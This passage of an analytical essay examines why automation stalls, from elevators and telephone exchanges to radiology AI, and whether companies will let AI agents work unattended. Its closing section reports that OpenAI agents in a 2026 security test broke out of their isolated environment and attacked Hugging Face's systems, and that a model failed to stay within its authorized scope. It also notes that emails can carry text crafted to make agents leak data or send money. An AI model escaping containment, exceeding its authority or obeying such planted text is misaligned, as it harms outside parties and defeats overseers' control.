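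Faster reading can increase the number of scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. At American hospitals that switched, emergency patients' X-ray reports took 38 hours instead of 76. No radiologists lost their jobs, according to Mousa, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Doctors began ordering whole-body CT scans that they had once reserved for exceptional injuries.

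Economists call this a Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases the total use of something. It probably explains much of what happened with digital images. It explains less of the recent growth, since fewer than half of radiologists were using AI in 2024 and many found that it added work. Radiologists would have been busy in 2026 even without AI, because older patients need more scans, more Americans have insurance, and emergency doctors order scans partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

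### Late or wrong

Some hospital executives think AI could already take over much of radiologists' work. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," said Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospital system. He and others cite lower costs and better results in mammography screening, and blame regulation for the delay. *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, the AuntMinnie article that quotes Katz, counters that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale.

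David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of New York City, spoke on the same panel as Katz but makes a narrower claim. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, he says that AI correctly reads 99.97 percent of essentially negative scans from low-risk patients. Taken literally, the figure is little evidence of safety, because software that called every scan normal would get all the negative ones right. Hospitals need to know how often a scan that the AI calls normal shows disease, and how many normal scans it can clear at that error rate.

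The claim that replacement is merely late is strongest for narrow, repetitive work, such as reading normal chest X-rays and doing the second reading of mammograms. The Swedish trial provides good evidence for mammograms, and countries where two people read each one could act on it now. For chest X-rays, Britain does not permit AI to read alone and the United States does not pay for it, so a lag may have begun in both countries, though the accuracy figures are too inconsistent to show when. For a full report on any scan, the delay still looks mostly like missing capability. That could change quickly. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects most jobs to be reasonably safe unless there is a sudden leap to general AI.

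Even if Hinton proves right about the direction, his advice would have done harm. Radiology training in the United States often takes five or six years after medical school, so doctors who started between 2016 and 2020 have now mostly finished. Suppose there were about 1,000 of them a year:

Radiologists missing today = 5 × 1,000 = 5,000

WFTV's *Are radiologists in demand?* puts the number of radiologists in the country at about 37,500 in 2025. Without those five classes, there would be about 13 percent fewer.

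## What ended each delay, and what the cases share

Unattended X-ray reading is too new to know how long its delay will last, but the eight older cases have run long enough to compare. The table gives one example from each. The loose count starts at the first demonstration and the strict count at the capability date. A question mark means that sources give different dates or that the date is inferred.

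| Case | First shown | Capability | Permission | Use | Loose count (years) | Strict count (years) | Main brake | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office elevators, New York | 1900 | 1950? | None needed | 1963–70? | 63–70 | 13–20 | Missing capability, then the cost of converting old towers | Better doors and group control, then renewal of old machinery |
| Airliners landing in fog | 1937 | 1969–75? | By 1969 | 1969–75? | 32–38 | About 0 | Missing capability | Duplicate autopilots |
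| Metros (Paris Line 1) | 1952 | 1998 or 2011? | 2004 | 2013 | 61 | 2–15 | Rebuilding a line in use | Old equipment wearing out |
| Mainline trains (Rio Tinto) | 2007 | End of 2017? | 2018 | 2019 | 12 | 1 | New signals and brakes | One owner completing them |
| Train crews (US firemen) | 1937 | 1952? | 1963 | 1964? | 27 | 12 | Labor agreement | Arbitration imposed by Congress |
| Trading floors (Bund futures) | 1977 | 1995? | 1990 | 1998 | 21 | 3 | Members' interests | A rival exchange |
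| Sedation (Sedasys) | By 2002 | 2007? | 2013 | Never | None | None | Payment | The maker withdrew it |
| Radiology (normal chest X-rays) | By 2022 | 2022? | 2022, in Europe | Not yet | At least 4 so far | 0–4 so far | Thin evidence, law and payment | Nothing yet |

A person stayed in charge throughout in the fog landing, firemen and Sedasys cases, so the dates in those rows mark a smaller step than unattended operation. The table omits passenger trains on ordinary main lines and full radiology reports because neither has a capability date yet.

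Six of the rows have both counts:

Loose counts added together = 216 to 229 years

Strict counts added together = 31 to 51 years

Strict share = 31 ÷ 216 ≈ 14 percent, to 51 ÷ 229 ≈ 22 percent

During roughly four-fifths of the apparent delay, the machine was not ready. Elevators and Line 1 account for more than half of that delay, but the result is similar without them: the machine was ready for about 17 percent of the remaining time.

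### How the six explanations fare

Public distrust explains at most part of each delay. The best evidence for it comes from New York in 1954, where building owners kept operators in automatic elevators until they thought their tenants were ready. Distrust explains a few years of delay after 1950, but the cost of converting older towers explains more. In the other cases, customers seldom had a choice. Few endoscopy patients had the chance to refuse Sedasys, because few hospitals bought it. Bund traders could choose freely, and most left the London floor within months.

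Safety rules delayed a finished machine in at most two cases. The FDA could arguably have approved Sedasys about three years earlier. British law bars software from reporting on chest X-rays without a human, though there is still little evidence that it could do so safely. In the other cases, regulators mostly kept pace with the engineers. Australia's regulator accredited Rio Tinto's trains within months of their first long run without a driver.

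The American rule on train crews is harder to classify because it affects the evidence as well as the decision. If the regulator approves few applications for one-person crews, the evidence about them will stay poor and the rule will continue to look reasonable.

The firemen are the only clear case of a labor agreement causing a delay, because they lost their jobs when the rules changed, even though the diesels had not. The case of Britain's passenger guards comes close, but some older trains and platforms also lacked suitable cameras. Unions had less effect on the timing in Paris and Western Australia, where employers could offer most drivers other work and consulted them while engineers were still building the systems. The elevator operators' unions also had little effect.

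Much of the remaining delay depended on who would gain and who would pay. LIFFE's members expected to lose from the change they were voting on. A clinic that used Sedasys would have paid for each use while the insurer kept the saving. An American hospital earns nothing from an X-ray that software reads alone. Owners of old office towers, by contrast, stood to gain from automatic elevators, but could sensibly wait until the old machinery needed replacing.

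Most of the delays that were long on the loose count happened because part of the capability was still missing, usually a part that the first demonstration had left out. In 1900 Otis could sell an elevator that stopped at the right floor by itself, but not one that could handle a crowd. The VC10's autopilot landed accurately long before its makers came close to stopping it from disconnecting for no reason, and they never fully solved that problem. RATP tested automatic driving in 1952 and was still working out how to protect passengers at curved platforms almost sixty years later. Elevator operators, pilots and train drivers had been doing this other work all along, so nobody had needed to list it.

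### Permission did not bring use

Use did not always rise soon after permission came, which suggests that permission was not always the main obstacle. At Rio Tinto, 51 of the 57 trains were running unattended nine months after accreditation. But Sedasys had hardly any buyers during its three years of approval. Pilots may let the autopilot land in clear weather, but by the usual rule of thumb they do so in about one in a hundred landings. Since 2022, European hospitals have been able to let ChestLink report normal chest X-rays, but few appear to have done so.

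Rio Tinto, airlines and clinics were all allowed to use their machines, but only Rio Tinto had much financial reason to. It no longer had to drive relief crews across the desert for each trip. An airline that lands automatically still pays both pilots, and a clinic with Sedasys lost money on every patient.

### When the decision passed to somebody who gained

Several delays ended after someone who stood to gain from automation got the power to decide. DTB, the Frankfurt exchange, had no floor traders to protect, and once traders could easily switch to it, the votes of the London exchange's members mattered much less. ICE put New York's oil traders under the same pressure in 2006. Chicago's main contracts faced no such rival for most of the period, and Chicago's delay lasted nine years by the strict count, compared with three in London.

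New metro lines had no drivers to reassign, so planners could choose driverless trains from the start. The first automatic elevators for busy offices likewise went into new buildings, in Dallas and New Orleans, where the owners had no operators to dismiss and no working machinery to scrap. Rio Tinto owned the mines, the track and the ore, so savings in one part of the company could pay for signals in another.

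Standing to gain from automation was not enough to end a delay. INTEX stood to gain from electronic futures trading in 1984, but it could not get traders to move together. When the decision did change hands, it did not always pass to a party that stood to gain. America's railroads had wanted to drop the fireman for years, but they could not do so until Congress took the decision away from both the railroads and the unions. On Line 1, the decision stayed with RATP throughout. The control equipment there had all worn out together, which made conversion much cheaper than it would have been at another time.

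### Telephone switching as a test

AT&T took decades to automate its telephone exchanges, even though it had a strong incentive and full control, which the pattern suggests should lead an owner to automate quickly. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. The first commercial system opened in La Porte, Indiana, in November 1892, according to Price (2019), *Goodbye, Operator*, an economic history article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last exchange in 1978.

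As with elevators, the early machines could not do the whole job. Feigenbaum and Gross quote an internal history in which AT&T's engineers tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it brought no real savings and no better service than operators gave. Mechanical switching needed about another decade to match the operators' speed and error rate. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to adopt it in large cities, and expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. That year is a reasonable capability date for big cities. Dial service covered 32 percent of the company's network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, so it became the usual method at some point in the 1930s:

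Count to the last exchange = 1978 − 1889 = 89 years

Loose count = (1930 to 1940) − 1889 = 41 to 51 years

Strict count = (1930 to 1940) − 1917 = 13 to 23 years

Counted strictly, the delay was about as long as the one for office elevators. The well-known figure of ninety years also includes the time before the machine was good enough and the time it took the machine to reach the last small towns.

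Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the slow start to the many other activities that depended on call switching. For example, callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers on the dial so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. The company also had to connect automatic exchanges to manual ones, issue new handsets and directories, teach customers to dial, and hire operators for the last few months before each changeover.

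Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show why a company might do nothing for years and then change everything. Each activity in the business involves a task of its own and one task that all the activities share, which here is switching. Automating either task cuts the activity's cost by α/2. Doing both by the same method, whether by hand or by machine, cuts it by a further β, because the two fit together. Take a starting cost of 1 and invented values of 0.2 for α and 0.15 for β:

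Both tasks by hand = 1 − 0.15 = 0.85

Only switching automated = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

Both tasks automated = 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65

Automating only the switchboard would raise this company's costs, while automating everything would lower them. But to automate everything, the company would have to buy new equipment for every activity at once, so it waits until the equipment is good or cheap enough to justify the whole expense.

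The slow finish had a different cause. The work of a manual exchange grows with the number of possible connections between its subscribers, which is Q × (Q − 1) ÷ 2 for Q subscribers:

450 subscribers = 450 × 449 ÷ 2 ≈ 101,000 connections

45,000 subscribers = 45,000 × 44,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.01 billion connections

An exchange with a hundred times as many subscribers has about ten thousand times as many connections, so the machine saved far more in a city than in a small town. Among the 50 largest cities in the study, 98 percent had converted at least partly by 1940. The share was 31 percent for cities ranked 101st to 500th and 7 percent for the rest. Santa Catalina Island, the last to convert, had about 2,000 residents.

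Price reports that the earliest automatic exchanges were mostly in small towns and rural areas, which seems to contradict this. Independent companies competing with AT&T's Bell System owned them. Automatic exchanges appealed to villages because they provided service at night and on weekends, when too few people called to justify paying an operator. In 1910 about 300,000 of the country's 11 million subscribers dialed their own calls, and they were the independents' customers. Bell's managers thought that operators gave better service and that dialing made the customer do the work. Bell then used its control of long-distance lines to defeat many independents or force them to sell. The companies keenest on automatic switching therefore lost much of their power to decide, the reverse of what happened in London's futures market.

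Accounts differ on why Bell changed its mind. Price thinks the main reason, apart from better technology, was probably the rise in wages during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs were no quicker to convert, which counts against a shortage of workers as the cause. But both accounts may be right, because a nationwide rise in wages would have affected every city and a comparison between cities could not detect it.

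Customers' fear explains very little of the delay. Some people resented having to dial, but subscribers of the independents had been doing it since 1892. Nor does regulation explain much, since local companies were often able to raise their rates when they introduced dial service. Britain and Australia, where the state postal services ran the telephones, took at least as long to get from their first automatic exchange to the last manual one:

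AT&T = 1978 − 1919 = 59 years

Britain = 1976 − 1912 = 64 years

Australia = 1991 − 1912 = 79 years

Three such different sets of rules are unlikely to have produced similar delays by themselves. But all three operators were near-monopolies, so the comparison cannot show whether competition would have shortened the delays. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, suggests that AT&T might have moved faster with rivals. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt it, because competitors would have split the customers, leaving each with fewer calls to pay for the machines. They cite research that found cement plants with more competitors were less likely to buy efficient kilns. The independents' early start is some evidence that rivals would have sped up AT&T, although the independents' small exchanges were also easier to automate.

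AT&T's record therefore does not disprove the pattern, but it limits how much an owner's incentive can explain, because a company that wants to automate and needs nobody's agreement may still have to redesign everything around the machine first.

### Cases chosen because they were slow

All nine examples, counting telephone switching, owe their place here to a delay that somebody noticed. They can help explain what causes delays, but not how common delays are. Suppose that 90 of every 100 automations come into ordinary use five years after the machine is ready, and that the other ten take twenty years:

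Average lag of all 100 = (90 × 5 + 10 × 20) ÷ 100 = 6.5 years

Average lag of the ten slow ones = 20 years

Anyone who studied only the ten cases would learn a lot about obstacles but overstate the typical lag threefold. Automations that were quickly allowed to run unattended are also harder to find in the records, because they led to fewer strikes, hearings and lawsuits.

The elevator is an especially unusual case, since Bessen found no other occupation in the 1950 census that had disappeared largely because of automation. The test is strict enough that telephone operators do not count as eliminated, though there were about 342,000 of them in the middle of the century and the American telecommunications industry employed only 1,460 by 2019. Even so, an occupation that vanished completely is a poor guide to how automation usually goes.

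Internet banking spread much faster. By 2003, about ten years after the web opened to the public, 90.5 percent of American banks with deposits over $300 million offered it, according to research that Price cites. Only 10.5 percent of banks with deposits under $25 million did, because a small bank had fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. Feigenbaum and Gross add that companies have been relatively quick to use AI to recommend products and detect financial fraud, compared with uses such as drug discovery, where the rest of the work has to change too. They make a comparison with hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly where it suited local conditions because they could plant it without farming very differently.

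Computer-aided mammography also spread quickly, but without good evidence that it helped. Nafziger (2010), in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, reported that the share of Medicare-paid screening mammograms that used it rose from about 5 percent in 2001 to about 27 percent in 2003, after Medicare agreed to cover it. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* found that three-quarters of all screening examinations used it by 2008, with slightly higher use in private offices than in hospitals.

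The results were poor. In the study of 43 clinics described in the radiology section, the share of healthy women whom doctors correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent at the clinics that installed the software, according to NEJM Clinician:

False alarms before = 1,000 × (1 − 0.902) = 98 per 1,000 healthy women

False alarms after = 1,000 × (1 − 0.872) = 128 per 1,000 healthy women

Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* attributes part of the problem to the software's false marks. There were about three on each normal screening examination, and a radiologist had to check them all. A later study of digital mammograms, summarized by 2 Minute Medicine, found no difference in accuracy between readings with and without the software. Radiologists who worked both ways found a smaller share of the cancers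 when they used it. The software's strict count would be negative because it came into ordinary use before it had a capability date.

Three conditions set these quick cases apart from the slow ones, and they mattered more than how impressive the machine was. Nobody had to agree to remove a person, since the radiologist kept reading mammograms and the bank kept its branches. The new tool fitted into work that people were already doing, and its buyers could expect to gain. Most of the slow cases lacked at least one of these conditions, and Sedasys arguably lacked all three.

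The mammography case also makes it harder to attribute the eight delays to excessive caution. Within ten years of approval, the software was used in three-quarters of screening examinations, on much weaker evidence than the makers of automatic landing systems had to produce. Medicare's payments encouraged doctors to use a tool that did not help patients, while the way insurers paid for endoscopy discouraged clinics from using one that seems to have worked well in Seattle. Neither the quick examples nor the slow ones are a random sample, so they cannot show how long a typical lag is, but the quick ones do show that a short lag can be as much of a mistake as a long one.

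## Whether AI agents will wait as long

A company can start using an AI agent in an afternoon. The agent runs on computers the company already owns or rents, so it needs no new equipment such as platform doors or brakes. Internet banking and computer-aided mammography also spread quickly, but people stayed in charge. How soon companies will let an agent work unattended is much harder to predict.

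### The argument for a long wait

Narayanan and a fellow Princeton computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, have made the fullest case that the wait will be long. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades. They divide the process into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, during which firms, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a breakthrough in methods does little to make diffusion faster.

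One limit is safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, largely, they argue, because anything more complex is hard to test. In one of their examples, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in the tests.

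Organizations also change slowly. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of a similar delay in generative AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using it, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours and raised labor productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percent:

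Gain per hour of use = 0.125 ÷ 0.5 = 0.875 ÷ 3.5 = 25 percent

The estimate therefore assumes a substantial gain for each hour of use. The total is small because people used the tools so little.

The third limit is that some skills can only be learned on the job. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how much each round of road testing could expand on the last. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so an agent may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

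If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the loose count for AI agents will be long, but the strict count could still be short. Hospitals that refused the sepsis tool were right to do so, and a car that is still learning to drive is not ready. Only the slow pace of organizations would hold back a machine that was already good enough. This distinction is important for deciding whether anyone is being too cautious, though it matters little for predicting when AI will change the economy, which is their main subject.

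### The objection that agents need no installation

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to transform the world much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Its 2025 reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they studied the most cautious users, whereas the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open a chatbot. The reply cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

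They also expect the most important early users to be the AI companies themselves, which are lightly regulated and could use agents to speed up their own research. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the original essay, suggests that AI might adapt to a job, whereas earlier machines required people to rearrange the job around them. It also suggests that bold firms might drive cautious ones out of business, much as the Frankfurt exchange took trading in Bund futures from London.

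Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that releasing a product does not mean people will use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. They also pointed to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

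The surveys presumably got such different answers because they asked different questions. In both, though, a doctor read the chatbot's answer and decided what to do with it, so both measured attended use. Attended use can spread fast because AI is easy to install. Easy installation also removes one cause of delay after the capability date, the conversion work that took RATP almost nine years on Line 1 after its board had approved it, but it gives nobody a reason to stop checking the answers.

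The 2026 critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* fairly points out that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep spreading gradually. LIFFE's members had years of good evidence that their trading floor would keep its business, then lost most of it within months. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two camps, the AI Futures side says it expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Much of the disagreement is therefore about future capability, and the history of elevators and trains is not enough to resolve it.

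### What people let coding agents do

The best direct evidence comes from software development, where people have given agents the most freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models, some from its coding agent, Claude Code, and others from outside developers' products. In Claude Code, the study timed each "turn", from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it.

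Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest ones grew rapidly. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. That figure has dipped since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and many returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

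The length of turns rose smoothly even when Anthropic released new models. The researchers reasoned that if better models were the only cause, it would have jumped with each release. They concluded that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it harder work, so existing models could handle more autonomy than they were exercising, a gap Anthropic calls a deployment overhang. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

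The inference is plausible, but it falls far short of establishing when agents gained the capability. A smooth curve could reflect growing trust, steady improvements to the product, or both. A short turn also doesn't show that the user was holding the agent back, because a one-line change takes a short turn however much the user trusts the agent. Anthropic also mentions an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would score zero on the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use.

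Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it earns more when customers leave its agents running for longer. It also recommends that governments not require a person to approve every action. The researchers acknowledge several limits, including that they saw only Anthropic's own customers and that Claude classified the data. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, who also sell AI, promote a similar story about models that can do more than people ask of them.

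New Claude Code users let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This is still attended operation by the definitions used for trains and elevators.

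The researchers examined about a million actions outside Claude Code, each a single use of a software tool. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of them, but this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Nearly half of the actions were in software development, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

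A newer study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions on how to build it. Users who understood the problem got more from the agent. Novices' sessions showed clear evidence of success, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users of at least intermediate skill. Most of the other sessions succeeded at least partly, but the researchers could not see whether anyone used the results.

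Both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, in which a person gives instructions. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. If companies are already running agents unattended, these figures would miss much of that work.

### More code, slightly more software

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) have since applied their argument to programmers in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They describe software work as a sandwich in which people decide what to build, agents now write much of the code, and people check the result and answer for it. The essay cites a study of 100,000 developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases.

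A simple calculation shows why the increase in releases could be so small. Earlier research found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time writing code. If agents reduced that time to nothing and the rest of the work stayed the same:

Extra output at 9 percent = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.09) − 1 ≈ 10 percent

Extra output at 61 percent = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.61) − 1 ≈ 156 percent

Share of the work that agents must remove for 30 percent more output = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 23 percent

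The observed gain fits easily within that range, but it does not show that agents cannot do the remaining work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will keep making decisions because, once an agent can make a decision, the valuable human decisions move to a higher level. But Claude already makes about 30 percent of planning decisions in Anthropic's data, so the boundary between human and agent decisions is not fixed.

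Reports of companies replacing staff with agents are mostly premature. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent because of AI they were already using. An analyst at the research firm Forrester says nine in ten companies preparing such cuts have no tested AI system ready to do the work. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, one company had said yes, accounting for 46 of the about 25,000 workers laid off in that period. Employers may have reasons not to admit it, so the true number could be higher.

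Agents may be slowing hiring more than they are causing layoffs. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that since ChatGPT's release, employment of American software engineers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The number of elevator operators in New York fell gradually, over at least thirteen years. Coding agents became widely useful only recently, so a similar decline would not be visible yet.

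### Which of the old brakes apply

The table contains rough judgments of whether each obstacle from the historical cases would slow an AI agent that was already good enough to work alone.

| Obstacle | Coding agent | Office agent | Clinical or financial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Rarely | Rarely | Often in medicine |
| Physical plant | No | No | Rarely |
| Surroundings that nobody can seal off | Partly | Yes | Yes |
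| Crew agreements | Rarely | Sometimes | Licensing has a similar effect |
| Liability | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Savings that go to somebody else | No | Rarely | Often in medicine |
| Difficulty of parallel running | No | Partly | Yes in medicine |
| Errors that nobody can undo | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |

No agency has to certify a coding agent before a company uses it, although regulators do check software that goes into aircraft or medical devices. Software that diagnoses disease usually needs approval. Finance is regulated more loosely, and regulators mostly police what firms do rather than approving each program. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which many people blamed partly on automated trading, regulators introduced new limits, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and automated trading continued within them.

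Agents need no platform doors, but they often need expensive preparation. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that fitting a general system to a particular company's work can cost more than the company gains unless it can spread the expense widely. Suppose, for illustration, that adapting an agent costs $500,000 and that it saves $20,000 a year for each employee who uses it:

Payback with 5 employees = 500,000 ÷ (5 × 20,000) = 5 years

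Payback with 100 employees = 500,000 ÷ (100 × 20,000) = 3 months

AT&T delayed automating its small exchanges for much the same reason. But software gets cheaper to adapt as models improve, and a better agent may do some of the adapting itself.

Automation is easier to leave unattended in a sealed environment. Metros could run without drivers partly because they kept everybody else off the track. A coding agent can work on an isolated copy of a program, where a mistake harms nobody until someone accepts the changes. An office agent is more like a train on open track with level crossings, because it has to read emails and web pages written by strangers, some of which may contain text designed to make it leak information or send money.

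Few software developers have contracts that fix how many people must do a job. Some office workers do, and unions may well seek more such contracts as agents improve. In medicine, licensing rules are stronger than a crew agreement because they apply to every employer and don't expire.

Liability affects all three types of agent, since a company is still responsible for a bad product or a missed diagnosis when its software is at fault. But a programmer can test the agent's work before anyone relies on it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so trust could develop more slowly there.

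The company that pays for a coding agent usually keeps the savings. Trading firms also keep what they save by automating, which may be why automated trading needed so little encouragement. A hospital may save nothing, as with Sedasys, a machine that automated sedation, and with software that reads X-rays without a radiologist.

Parallel running is where agents differ most from the older machines. Suppose a company wants evidence that its agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one task in 1,000. It needs about 3,000 tasks without a serious mistake. If each takes ten minutes and 100 copies of the agent work at once:

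Time needed = 3,000 ÷ 100 × 10 minutes = 300 minutes, or 5 hours

Airlines needed years to collect a comparable number of automatic landings. Faster testing helps only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and somebody can tell when the agent has made a mistake. Software tests make mistakes in code fairly easy to detect, but a hospital might wait months to learn whether a patient the agent sent home was healthy.

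Errors in code are also easier to reverse, because developers keep earlier versions. Anthropic's researchers judged that only 0.8 percent of the actions in their sample could not be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Even a small share adds up over a long task. A typical Claude Code session has about four prompts, each followed by about ten actions. If the same 0.8 percent applied:

Chance of at least one irreversible action = 1 − 0.992^40 ≈ 27 percent

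The share is probably lower for ordinary coding and higher for agents that handle messages or payments. Companies can have a person approve just those few actions, which would cost far less than watching everything. The agent would still be attended, but one person could look after many agents at once.

On these grounds, coding agents should go from working to being allowed to run unattended much faster than elevators or trading floors did. Office agents would face few formal barriers, but they would work in less controlled settings and more of their errors would be irreversible. Clinical agents would face nearly all the obstacles that have slowed radiology.

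### Whether radiology is a fair guide

People who expect AI to change work slowly often cite radiologists, whose numbers have grown since Hinton advised against training them. Narayanan used them as a case study in a talk on the argument that AI is a normal technology. He suggested that they have kept their jobs for some reason other than a particular skill at which they outperform AI, and that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

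Critics answer that radiology is a poor guide because American rules on licensing, payment and insurance give its workers unusual protection. Even if radiologists keep their jobs under those rules, bookkeepers and customer-service staff may still lose theirs, because an employer can replace them without asking a regulator or an insurer.

The critics are right that these protections are unusual, but their argument is strongest if the software was already good enough and only the rules prevented its use. The evidence from hospitals is against that for most of a radiologist's work. For the same reason, Narayanan's remark that radiologists have no identified advantage seems to overrate the software. Some of the rules may themselves exist because the tools are not reliable enough.

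Software development is a better test because it has few legal barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if programmers have kept their jobs even there, most other occupations should be safer still. But agents improved at coding partly because code is easy to test, and an occupation with clear, repetitive tasks and less need for judgment could lose jobs sooner than programming. Coding agents are also too new to show how long it will take before they are allowed to run unattended.

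### Incidents, pauses and laws in 2026

Events in 2026 gave companies new reasons to keep supervising agents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that their isolated test environment relied on, got out, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, described the attack as very sophisticated and accidental on OpenAI's part. Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline.

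OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said the company had dropped plans to release a newer model in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

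These pauses look like responses to missing capability. An agent that completes every task but sometimes breaks into another company's computers is not doing the job safely, just as a person who did so would not be. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to carry on, so excessive caution is an unlikely explanation. The operator of the Yokohama line made a similar choice in 2019, when it put drivers back on its trains after a train set off in the wrong direction. The pauses happened even inside an AI company, where the AI Futures Project expected the fewest obstacles.

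The incident also shows a difficulty the older machines did not have. Elevators became safer as they got better at stopping level with the floor, but an agent that gets better at finding flaws in software can do more damage when it exceeds its instructions, and may be harder to keep in an isolated environment. Its capability date could therefore move later as its skill increases, unless it also becomes more reliable at staying within limits. This applies mainly to the most capable agents with wide access to computers and networks, and is weak evidence against letting a much more limited agent sort invoices.

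New laws have mostly concerned decisions about individuals. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to personally review any denial based on medical necessity, and forbids relying solely on a recommendation from another source. California has had a similar rule since 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

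Rules on insurance denials would make sense even if the software were accurate, because an insurer saves money by refusing treatment and the patient bears the cost. They guard against the insurer as much as against the machine. Whether they work depends on how much time the doctor has. If one doctor had to review 400 denials in an eight-hour day:

Time for each denial = 8 × 3,600 ÷ 400 = 72 seconds

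A doctor with 72 seconds would probably approve most of what the software recommended. Anthropic similarly argues that requiring approval of every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from that conclusion, but the mammography experiment gives it some support, because specialists missed cancers that the software had not marked. A law can keep a person in the process for decades without ensuring that the person checks anything. To learn whether such a rule is still useful, regulators could record how often reviewers overturn the software's recommendations and how often they are right to do so.
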